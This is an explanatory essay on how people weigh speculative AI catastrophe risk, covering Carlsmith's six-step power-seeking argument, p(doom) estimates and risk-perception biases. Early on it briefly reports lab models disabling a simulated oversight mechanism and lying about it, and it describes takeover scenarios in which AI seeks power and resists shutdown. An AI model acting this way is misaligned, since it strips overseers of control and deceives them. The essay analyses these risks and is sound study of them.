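# How people and researchers weigh speculative, conditional catastrophic risks from AI

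## What makes a catastrophe speculative and conditional

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI), such as fraud and faked intimate images, have already happened. Others have not, and would come about only if a series of uncertain developments all took place. The case for worrying about them consists mostly of argument. The gravest of these feared outcomes are human extinction and a permanent loss of people's control over their own future. Nuclear war and engineered diseases raised the problem of how to weigh such dangers before AI did. Psychologists, forecasters, philosophers and public officials have all had to work on this problem, and they disagree about both the methods and the answers.

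### A story with four links

In one widely discussed scenario, a company builds AI systems that outperform people at tasks such as planning, research and persuasion. The systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and the safeguards meant to catch the problem fail. By the time people react, the systems hold too much power for anyone to take back, and the harm is irreversible. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped prepare, calls this "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

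Each step depends on the ones before it, and any of them could fail to happen. Sceptics cited by Bengio and colleagues argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the scenario more finely, into six claims about the years up to 2070: (1) building AI systems with the necessary abilities becomes possible and affordable; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use; (4) some of these power-seeking systems cause over a trillion dollars' worth of damage; (5) the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity; and (6) that outcome is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith assesses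 each claim assuming the earlier ones are true.

Researchers have seen small versions of individual steps toward a catastrophe, but nobody has seen the full sequence. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent learned to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, having learned an unintended goal. In other laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. By that September, according to the Axios news explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all*, there were real cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

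### Conditional, speculative, improbable

Conditional, speculative and unlikely are separate properties, and a risk can have one without the others. People often apply all three words to the loss-of-control story as though they meant much the same thing.

A risk is *conditional* when the harm happens only if several earlier conditions hold. Such a risk can still be common and well understood. In a fatal car crash, for example, a driver looks away, another car is in the path, and the brakes and seat belts fail to prevent a death. Crashes like this happen every day in any large country, and insurers use records of them to price the risk.

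A risk is *speculative* when the case for it rests mainly on argument and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate its frequency. Such a risk can still be probable. President Kennedy is said to have once put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at somewhere between one in three and even. The philosopher Nick Bostrom repeats the story in *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper in which he set out the idea of an existential risk. No two nuclear powers had ever fought such a war, so Kennedy could not have based his estimate on past frequency. The estimate may have been far too high, but the lack of a precedent was no reason to think so.

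The asteroid Bennu poses a risk that is improbable but not speculative. Scientists tracked it by radio and computer model, and a spacecraft spent more than two years close to it. From these measurements, NASA estimates a 1 in 2,700 chance (about 0.037%) that Bennu will strike the Earth on 24 September 2182, and about a 1 in 1,750 chance that it will strike at any time up to the year 2300. Bennu has never hit the Earth either, but the estimate is based on an observed orbit and well-tested physics, so it depends little on argument. Like the AI story, the Bennu risk is conditional. NASA's *OSIRIS-REx Sheds Light on Hazardous Asteroid Bennu* explains that an impact late in the 22nd century requires Bennu to first pass through a "gravitational keyhole", a small region of space, during a flyby in 2135. An improbable event need not be conditional, however, since drawing the one short straw out of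 2,700 has the same odds and doesn't depend on a chain of earlier events.

The AI story is conditional and, taken as a whole, speculative, but that does not settle whether it is also improbable. Bostrom pointed out in a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), that a probability that is hard to quantify need not be negligible. The fact that it is hard to quantify is also no evidence that it is large.

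The record is also empty of human extinctions because only survivors can consult it. *Existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, states that observers who exist now have zero chance of finding an existential catastrophe in their past, however dangerous that past was. This holds only for extinction, since a humanity that had lost its power could still look back on the loss. Bostrom takes some comfort from hundreds of thousands of years of human survival, but only about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, where the geological record and scientific models support the same conclusion. Humanity has no comparable history of surviving new technologies.

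### Putting numbers on belief

When there is no frequency to count, a probability usually means a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number. If a traveller is as willing to bet that a cave contains a lion as to bet on drawing the one black ball from a bag of fifty, the traveller's credence in the lion is 2%. Bostrom uses the example of the cave to show that a place can be unsafe to enter even if it is empty, because a decision has to rest on what one can know beforehand. Before the first atomic explosion, there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk at the time, given what people then knew. He also notes that bets are a problematic way to explain such beliefs, because nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction.

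A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The notation P(B | A) stands for the probability of B given A. Imagine someone with a credence of 50% that companies will build very powerful AI systems this century, and of 20% that a catastrophe will follow if they do. If no such catastrophe can happen without the systems, this person's overall credence in it is

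P(built) × P(catastrophe | built) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%.

The conditional estimate of 20% and the overall estimate of 10% express the same belief. People get confused when someone quotes the 20% without the "if". The same multiplication applies to longer chains of conditions, though multiplying many steps introduces other problems.

*Expected value* is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives, with a 99% chance of losing none, has an expected loss of 10 lives. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time, which leaves room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Philosophers dispute whether decisions should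 rest on such a calculation, but it explains why some people take even very small probabilities of extinction seriously.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects or power, though definitions vary. Bostrom's original wording covers the annihilation of intelligent life that began on Earth and any permanent, drastic curtailment of its potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term for several distinct endpoints, including extinction, permanent disempowerment and irreversible collapse of civilisation, and warns against directly combining estimates that use different endpoints, time spans or assumptions. For example, if the 20% given by the imaginary forecaster above consists of 4% for extinction and 16% for permanent disempowerment with survivors, the same forecaster's unconditional estimate for extinction alone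 should be 0.5 × 0.04, which is 2%.

All of these ambiguities affect *p(doom)*, the informal name for someone's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The forecaster's p(doom) could be 20%, 10% or 2%, depending on how the listener understands the question. There is also no standard method for estimating it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that each estimate reflects one person's judgement about how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to control and how well governments will respond. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such a figure is "just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios).

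Guesses about the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the probability effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. Surveys of researchers find many answers in between. Carlsmith estimated about 5% for his six-step scenario in April 2021 and had moved above 10% by May 2022, calling the estimate "highly-unstable". Describing AI catastrophe as a "low-probability, high-impact" risk therefore takes a side. The description fits LeCun's estimate but not Yampolskiy's, and Carlsmith's later figure is also high for a risk described as low-probability.

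### False alarm and neglect

Anyone who has to make decisions based on such numbers can either raise a false alarm, by acting on a danger that does not exist, or neglect a real one. Bengio and colleagues call the policy version of this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. A false alarm can also do harm because keeping AI out of critical settings, for example, may forfeit much of the good it could do there.

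In most areas of life, people limit their neglect of risks by trial and error. A bridge falls or an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, and engineers change the design. This method is brutal, but it works because the damage stays contained and the survivors can apply the lesson. It stops working if a single failure is final. Bostrom concludes that existential risks leave "no opportunity to learn from errors" and so require foresight and preventive action. Carlsmith adds a reason specific to AI, which is that a capable system seeking power might copy itself and work against attempts to stop it. The damage would then become harder to contain as it spread, as with an escaped engineered virus.

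Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) that tests on weaker AI systems cannot fully stand in for the dangerous case, much as watching how someone handles ten dollars does not show whether to trust them with a billion. He takes an example of an uncorrectable mistake from engineering history. NASA's engineers knew that nobody could repair the Viking 1 lander on Mars by hand, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to improve its handling of the battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA lost it for good.

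Other researchers think this leaves out too much. In passages collected by a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano expects people to learn a great deal about controlling AI from experiments and ordinary failures, and Sam Marks suggests that systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to adjust. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied the value of such lessons and doubts only that they will be enough. The two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from survivable failures will carry over to a failure they could not survive. The loss of Viking 1 is evidence that careful people can lose a project they cannot revisit, but it does not settle this disagreement or establish the odds for AI. Another commenter observed that Germany had only one attempt at invading France in 1940 and succeeded.

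False alarms are in principle easier to undo than neglect, since a government can repeal a rule that proves pointless, but they can be hard to recognise. If a feared catastrophe never happens, that may be because the precautions worked or because the danger was never real. An extreme precaution might even be irreversible. Bostrom classes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as an existential catastrophe, and an irreversible ban on essential technology might lead to it. Trial and error still helps least with neglect, because the catastrophe that reveals the mistake may leave no chance to correct it.

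Someone weighing such a scenario must first notice how fear affects their judgement, then break the scenario into steps, ask experts and forecasters for probabilities, and allow for the chance that the whole argument is wrong. They must then decide how much a small probability should count, what to do when no probability is defensible, when to revise the estimate, what to say in public, and how an institution can act before there is proof.

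## What a frightening scenario does to judgement

When a harm becomes a hundred times more likely, the expected loss also grows a hundredfold, but fear grows by less. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued in *Risk as Feelings* that people's emotional reactions to a risk often diverge from their own considered assessment of it. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, mention a 1975 experiment in which volunteers waiting for an electric shock had much the same heart rate whether the shock was certain or had only a 50% chance of coming.

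One explanation is that people react to a mental picture of an outcome, and the picture doesn't reflect how likely the outcome is. According to *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting* (2020), a 0% chance of a car crash brings to mind a safe car, while any chance above zero brings to mind a crash. The picture for 10% looks much like the picture for 20%. Few people can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at exactly zero, so someone who puts it at 0.1% may picture the same disaster as someone who puts it at 10%.

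### Nearly the same price for 1% and 99%

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is while hardly responding to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named it in *Probability Neglect* (2002). The best-known evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), which asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock and name the most they would pay to avoid it. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, people offered about 18 times as much to avoid the 99% chance as the 1% chance.

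Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, treat the shock result as a sign that people overreact to small risks. The figures are equally consistent with people underreacting to large ones. If $10 is a fair price for avoiding a 99% chance of a shock, avoiding a 1% chance is worth about ten cents, and $7 is far too much. But if $7 is fair for the 1% chance, avoiding the 99% chance is worth nearly $700, and $10 is far too little. The first reading is the natural one for a brief shock, but it relies on what everyone already knows about shocks rather than on the experiment.

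The 2001 paper has a poor replication record. In another of its studies, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. The kiss was preferred by 35% when the prize was certain and by 70% when there was only a 1% chance of getting it. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this study with 7,218 people and found 51% and 47% respectively, a tiny difference in the opposite direction. FORRT, which keeps a public list of replications, records no other attempt at the paper. *Many Labs 2* did not repeat the shock study, so that study's results still come from a single experiment with imaginary shocks.

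Better evidence comes from experiments that compare the same person's choices under different conditions. Pachur and colleagues asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid each of twelve drug side effects. A student might say 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. That student would then choose between a drug with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia, and later between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.5 francs, so a student who weighs probabilities should prefer the second option both times, while one who looks only at the worst outcome will prefer the first.

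The choices of 5% of the students best fitted the rule of ignoring probabilities when money was at stake, compared with 45% when side effects were. In a later study by the same team, 96 students had to click on boxes to see each piece of information, and the shares were 21% for money and 76% for side effects. They looked up probabilities as often as outcomes when money was at stake, but less often than outcomes when side effects were. Philips, Pachur and colleagues found the same pattern in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, a study of 153 students in Belgium, about 61% of whom ignored probabilities when choosing between drugs.

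Emotion may not be the whole cause. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, point out that it is easy to multiply $20 by 10% and hard to multiply insomnia by anything. They argue that people are less sensitive to probability whenever the outcome is not a sum of money. Philips and colleagues reply that the gap in sensitivity persists when experimenters print each student's own price beside the side effect. *Feeling the numbers* (2014) also reports that people are less sensitive to probability when a $100 voucher pays for a romantic dinner than when it pays an electricity bill. Human extinction is both terrifying and very hard to price, so either account would predict that people are less sensitive to its probability.

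Vivid wording can also make people less sensitive to probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Harvard students who read a plain description offered an average of $241 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $59 to remove a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. Other students, who read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful", offered $250 and $211 for the same risks, although the added wording told them almost nothing new about cancer. The groups were very small, with fewer than twenty students in those whose size the table gives, so the result is only suggestive.

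Sunstein worries that regulators may spend heavily for little gain if frightened voters demand action against a danger regardless of its probability. He argues that American courts have sometimes checked this tendency, though without describing it in psychological terms. In a 1980 case about the cancer-causing chemical benzene, the Supreme Court's leading opinion required the workplace safety agency to show a "significant" risk before regulating. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), an appeals court struck down a ban on most uses of asbestos because its costs were out of proportion to its benefits.

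Both tests work only if somebody can estimate the probability. Sunstein limits his own argument to such cases, and says that where nobody can assign probabilities, people "might do well to focus on the worst case". It is therefore harder to say when neglecting the probability of a speculative risk is a mistake.

### Dread and the unfamiliar

Some dangers frighten people much more than others that kill as many. In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Forty members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, as did 30 students, while 15 professional risk assessors put it 20th. Yet the League members and students also thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They worried about an exceptional year, in which they expected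 a great many deaths. That worry is not obviously irrational, and an annual average leaves it out.

To find out what makes a hazard frightening, researchers in this tradition ask people to rate it on several scales. Hussain, Mata and Wulff's *Semantic Accounts of Risk Perception* lists the main scales, including whether exposure is voluntary and whether the hazard is controllable, fatal, new or understood by science. The ratings tend to cluster into two broad qualities, dread and unfamiliarity. Loss of control over AI would score high on both. It would be fatal or permanent, nobody would have volunteered for it, and by definition nobody could control it.

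Several teams have since applied these methods to AI. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, by the same three researchers, included AI among 1,004 sources of risk. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to each rate 15 of 71 statements on what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to perceiving humans as a threat. Whether people expected a development had no significant relationship to how risky they thought it was (a correlation of 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match). This may reflect probability neglect, but the correlation compares average ratings for the 71 statements, so it is weak evidence of how any one person thinks. Some respondents may also have taken "risk" to mean how bad the development would be if it happened.

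Brauner and colleagues found a stronger link between risk and benefit. The riskier a development seemed, the less useful people thought it (a correlation of −0.52). The riskier developments may really be less useful, but experiments suggest that feeling plays a part. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two large studies confirming an earlier finding that people who learn that a technology is riskier also come to think it less beneficial, and the reverse. A person frightened by an AI scenario may therefore think the technology less beneficial without having learned anything about its benefits.

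### Why a longer story feels more likely

Dread affects how people respond to a probability, and detail in a scenario can change the probability they give. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 participants at a conference of professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together.

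Those answers cannot both be right. Any future containing an invasion and a suspension also contains a suspension, so

P(invasion and suspension) = P(suspension) × P(invasion | suspension) ≤ P(suspension).

Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. Students also made it when they put the probability of a California earthquake causing a flood that drowns over 1,000 people at 3.1%, but the probability of a flood drowning over 1,000 people anywhere in North America at only 2.2%. The added detail supplies a cause. An invasion explains a breakdown in relations that would otherwise seem to have no cause, and people then mistake a good explanation for a high probability.

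People can make the same mistake with AI scenarios. Suppose a story has an AI system copy itself to rented computers, earn money online, pay unsuspecting people to assemble a virus and release it. Each step makes the next easier to picture but lowers the probability of the whole story. The story must be less likely than the broader claim that AI will somehow kill most people, because that claim covers this route and every other. Showing that one detailed story is improbable is therefore only weak evidence against the broader claim.

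In the 1990s Tversky and Derek Koehler developed *support theory*, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. The same event can therefore seem more probable once someone "unpacks" it, or spells out what it contains. Stanford students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had natural causes at 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. Sunstein and Zeckhauser report a more extreme case, in which people offered more for flight insurance against "terrorism" than for flight insurance against all causes, including terrorism.

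A long list of ways AI could go wrong may inflate people's estimates of the risk, but an incomplete list can make them too low. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with a final branch for "all other problems". When they removed several major causes, the probability people gave to that branch should have risen from about 8% to 47%. It rose only to 14%, so people largely overlooked the missing causes. With no past AI catastrophes to learn from, nobody knows how much a list of AI risks leaves out.

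### How alarm spreads

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Sunstein notes that the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then declines as memories fade. An earthquake provides some evidence about the risk of earthquakes, but talking about a danger can make it easier to imagine without providing any evidence. According to Sunstein and Zeckhauser, discussing a small risk raises people's concern even when the discussion consists mostly of trustworthy assurances that the risk is tiny.

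Timur Kuran and Sunstein described in 1999 how this can spread through a society, in what they called an *availability cascade*. A few people voice alarm. Others who know little about the subject take the alarm as evidence and repeat it, so the next listeners hear it from more people. Concern for reputation adds to the pressure, since someone with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous, and a politician may act to avoid seeming idle. Eventually, a thousand people may be repeating a claim that rests on a single report, each mistaking the repetition for independent evidence.

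Kuran and Sunstein's best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a buried chemical dump. After residents raised the alarm in 1978, the government moved hundreds of families away, and in 1980 Congress passed a national law on toxic waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the evidence of harm to health never justified the scale of the reaction. The chemicals had leaked, though, so a cascade can exaggerate a real hazard. Precautions can also cause harm. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 extra road deaths within a year.

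The same social pressures can produce silence. If people laugh at talk of human extinction, a worried researcher has a reason to say nothing, and everyone else takes the silence as reassurance. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported it, but somebody reported it in only 38% of groups of three, apparently because each person saw the others staying calm.

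### Rounding a danger down to zero

Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment in an early essay, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), which is mostly about why people might take such risks too lightly. He also cites a survey that asked how much people would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If concern hardly grows with the number of victims, the worst catastrophes get much less attention than their size warrants. Yudkowsky adds that people seem to switch to a different way of thinking when they consider extinction, and those who would never hurt a child wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive.

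Learning about a rare danger from experience can make it look smaller. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered students a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read a description of the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had to learn the odds by trying each option as often as they liked before choosing. The second group typically tried each option only about seven times. The chance of seeing no loss in seven tries of the gamble is 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 48%, so many of them had never seen it produce a loss.

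People tend to act as if they give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience. In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020) regard the existence of some such gap as well established but its causes as unclear. The gap may be one source of disagreement over AI, because someone who uses AI systems every day without incident is learning from experience, while someone who reads a scenario is learning from a description.

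Some people treat a small risk as no risk. Sunstein counts this as a form of probability neglect, and observes that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. In laboratory insurance markets run by Gary McClelland and colleagues, people facing a 1% chance of a loss tended to offer either nothing for insurance or much more than the expected loss. Averaging these offers would suggest a moderate level of concern that hardly anyone felt.

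### A biased reaction is no evidence of safety

Even if people fear AI catastrophe because it is vivid, it does not follow that there is little to fear, although critics of AI risk sometimes draw that conclusion. In the shock experiment, people facing a 99% chance of a shock reacted almost exactly like people facing a 1% chance. An observer who saw only their reactions could not tell which group was likely to be shocked.

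Suppose someone thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, then learns that the public is terrified of it. If the public would be just as terrified either way, the estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall only if imaginary dangers are more likely than real ones to terrify people, and these experiments don't show that. When Sunstein and Zeckhauser call the fear of snipers or airport terrorism an overreaction, they rely on separate evidence that the danger was small, whereas people disagree about how large the danger from AI is.

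Finding a bias can still be a good reason to change one's mind. Someone whose 30% credence rested only on a gripping story should go back to whatever the rest of the evidence supports, which might be 1% or 20%. The same applies to someone who puts the risk near zero only because nothing has gone wrong so far. Yudkowsky ends his essay by warning that almost any uncomfortable truth will resemble some known bias, and he advises people to deal with an opponent's factual errors before diagnosing psychological ones.

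### Checks to run on oneself

Taking more time is probably not enough to make people consider probabilities. In the experiment by Philips and colleagues, students told to take their time ignored probabilities as often as students told to hurry. A more direct check is to change the probability and see whether the decision changes. Someone who puts an AI catastrophe at 10% and supports a particular response, such as a halt to development, can ask what they would support at 0.1%. If the answer is exactly the same, the probability may be playing no part in the decision. The same may be true of someone who would do nothing at 0.1% and still do nothing at 10%.

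An unchanged answer can be reasonable. A precaution that requires little may be worthwhile at both figures, and anyone who accepts Bostrom's calculation about future lives will consider even a 0.1% risk enormous. But people whose answer stays the same should be able to give such a reason. It also helps to write down what the response would require people to give up, since Sunstein suggests that people pay more attention to probability when they can clearly see what they would lose by ignoring it.

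A second check helps readers avoid overrating a scenario because it is detailed. Before reading it, they write down how likely they think the outcome alone is, for example that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Afterwards, they estimate the probability of the outcome again, and then that of the scenario, which must be lower. If their estimate for the outcome has risen, they should be able to name something they learned, such as a way it could happen that they had not considered or a safeguard that turned out to be weak. If they can say only that the disaster is now easier to picture, their first estimate was probably better.

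Counting cases can make the logic easier to see. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% made that error. Someone judging an AI scenario can likewise imagine 1,000 possible futures, count those in which the outcome happens, and then count those in which it happens the way the story describes. But counts can also make a risk seem larger than it is. In a study described in Yudkowsky's blog post *The Affect Heuristic*, people judged a disease that kills 1,286 out of every 10,000 people to be more dangerous than one that is 24.14% likely to be fatal, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. It is safer to turn the count back into a percentage before deciding how worried to be.

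## Breaking a scenario into steps and multiplying

A scenario that is easy to picture can feel more likely than it is. One remedy is to split the scenario into steps, assign a probability to each and multiply the probabilities.

The first task is to fix an outcome and a date, such as "AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity by 2070". "AI goes badly wrong" is too vague to have a probability. Then comes a list of the things that must happen along the way. Each one gets a probability on the assumption that everything before it on the list has already happened. For steps S<sub>1</sub> to S<sub>n</sub>, the chance that the whole chain happens is

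P(S<sub>1</sub>) × P(S<sub>2</sub> | S<sub>1</sub>) × P(S<sub>3</sub> | S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub>) × … × P(S<sub>n</sub> | all the earlier steps).

Three steps with probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25% give a combined probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1, or 10%. The formula is a theorem that holds for any chain of events, but the list of steps and the probabilities can still be wrong. The later probabilities are usually the hardest to estimate, because they apply only if several surprising things have already happened.

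### Carlsmith's estimate

The standard example for AI is the six-step argument that Carlsmith published in April 2021. These were his original numbers:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building the relevant AI systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
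| 4. Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first step was Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, and he invited readers to substitute their own. He gave the second step a 20% chance of failing because companies might get by with collections of specialised tools that never plan as a single agent. On the third step, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but he was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaved well in the situations it would actually face.

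On the fourth step, he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings, but he also expected less responsible developers to continue anyway and put pressure on the rest. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than all of humanity being permanently disempowered. He had not thought much about the sixth.

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would probably add a point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six steps. He warned that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that low inputs gave a total of about 1% and high inputs about 40%. Raising the probability of each of the first five steps by only ten percentage points increases the total to 12%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 1.8%. When he raised his estimate above 10% in May 2022, he gave no new numbers for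 the steps.

Reviewers of the report gave overall figures ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so the method does not produce agreement, but it does help people find out what they disagree about. The highest figure came from *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, in which the AI safety researcher Nate Soares used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. Its three steps are that the systems become feasible, that safe ones are much harder to build, and that dangerous ones then cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these steps 65%, 35% and 20%, and Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%. The two are fairly close on whether the systems will arrive by 2070, and they disagree mostly about how hard it is to make such systems safe and whether people could recover from a failure.

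### How the total can come out too low

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave each a 50% chance, and 0.5<sup>6</sup> is about 1.6%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Multiplying Silver's numbers gave a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such questions, put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

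Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he called the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages. The nomination alone is weak evidence that Silver's estimate was too low, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, although the people betting in March also knew much that Silver could not have known in August. A candidate who has survived four hard stages is probably stronger than expected, and so more likely to survive the fifth. Yudkowsky thinks even people who know to raise the probabilities of later stages don't raise them enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

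The error can be large when the steps share a cause. Suppose a scenario has three steps, and each has a 90% chance if AI companies are careless but only a 10% chance if they are careful. If carelessness and care are equally likely, each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

½ × 0.9<sup>3</sup> + ½ × 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.365, or 36.5%.

If the first step happens, the companies are probably careless, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If both happen, the chance of the third is 89%. Leaving all three at 50% treats linked steps as independent and understates the risk by nearly two-thirds.

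In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith accepted some of this. He was considering a higher probability for his fifth step, since if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to take over completely. But he doubted that all his steps were so closely linked. For example, how hard it is to make AI safe seems to have little to do with when AI arrives.

People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any step cannot give a six-step event more than a 26% chance, or a ten-step event more than 11%, however likely it really is. Soares observed that trying to look "reasonably uncertain" pushes the probability of every step towards 50%, and the total for n steps towards 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and he found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% fell between the two. Carlsmith's three-step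 version also comes to about 5%, but it should be higher if Soares's explanation is right. This is only weak evidence in Carlsmith's favour, because he tried to make the two versions agree.

According to *multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, such arguments may sound more persuasive to readers who have heard of the conjunction fallacy and who may have learned to distrust anyone who claims to be 90% sure. But the markets implied a 74% chance that Trump would get through the last two stages, which required probabilities of about 90% for one and 80% for the other.

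A chain can also miss other routes to the same end. If one route to catastrophe has a 5% chance and a second, independent route also has a 5% chance, the total is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975, or 9.75%.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his six steps give only a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second step, or release one by accident. He thought the routes he had left out added little to the risk of a power-seeking catastrophe, whereas Soares thought they added more. Carlsmith also left out the danger of people using obedient AI to do terrible things.

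Not everyone agrees that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky's "ridiculous and egregious" example was a page on which the programmer Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he considered one far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used such breakdowns all the time. That is one person's memory, but Yudkowsky's case against the method also rests on very few examples.

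### How the total can come out too high

Yudkowsky advises people not to multiply stages at all. The alternative is to judge the outcome directly, but Carlsmith notes that using very few steps, or none, can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also had general doubts about his own scenario because it seemed "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions usually turn out to be mistaken.

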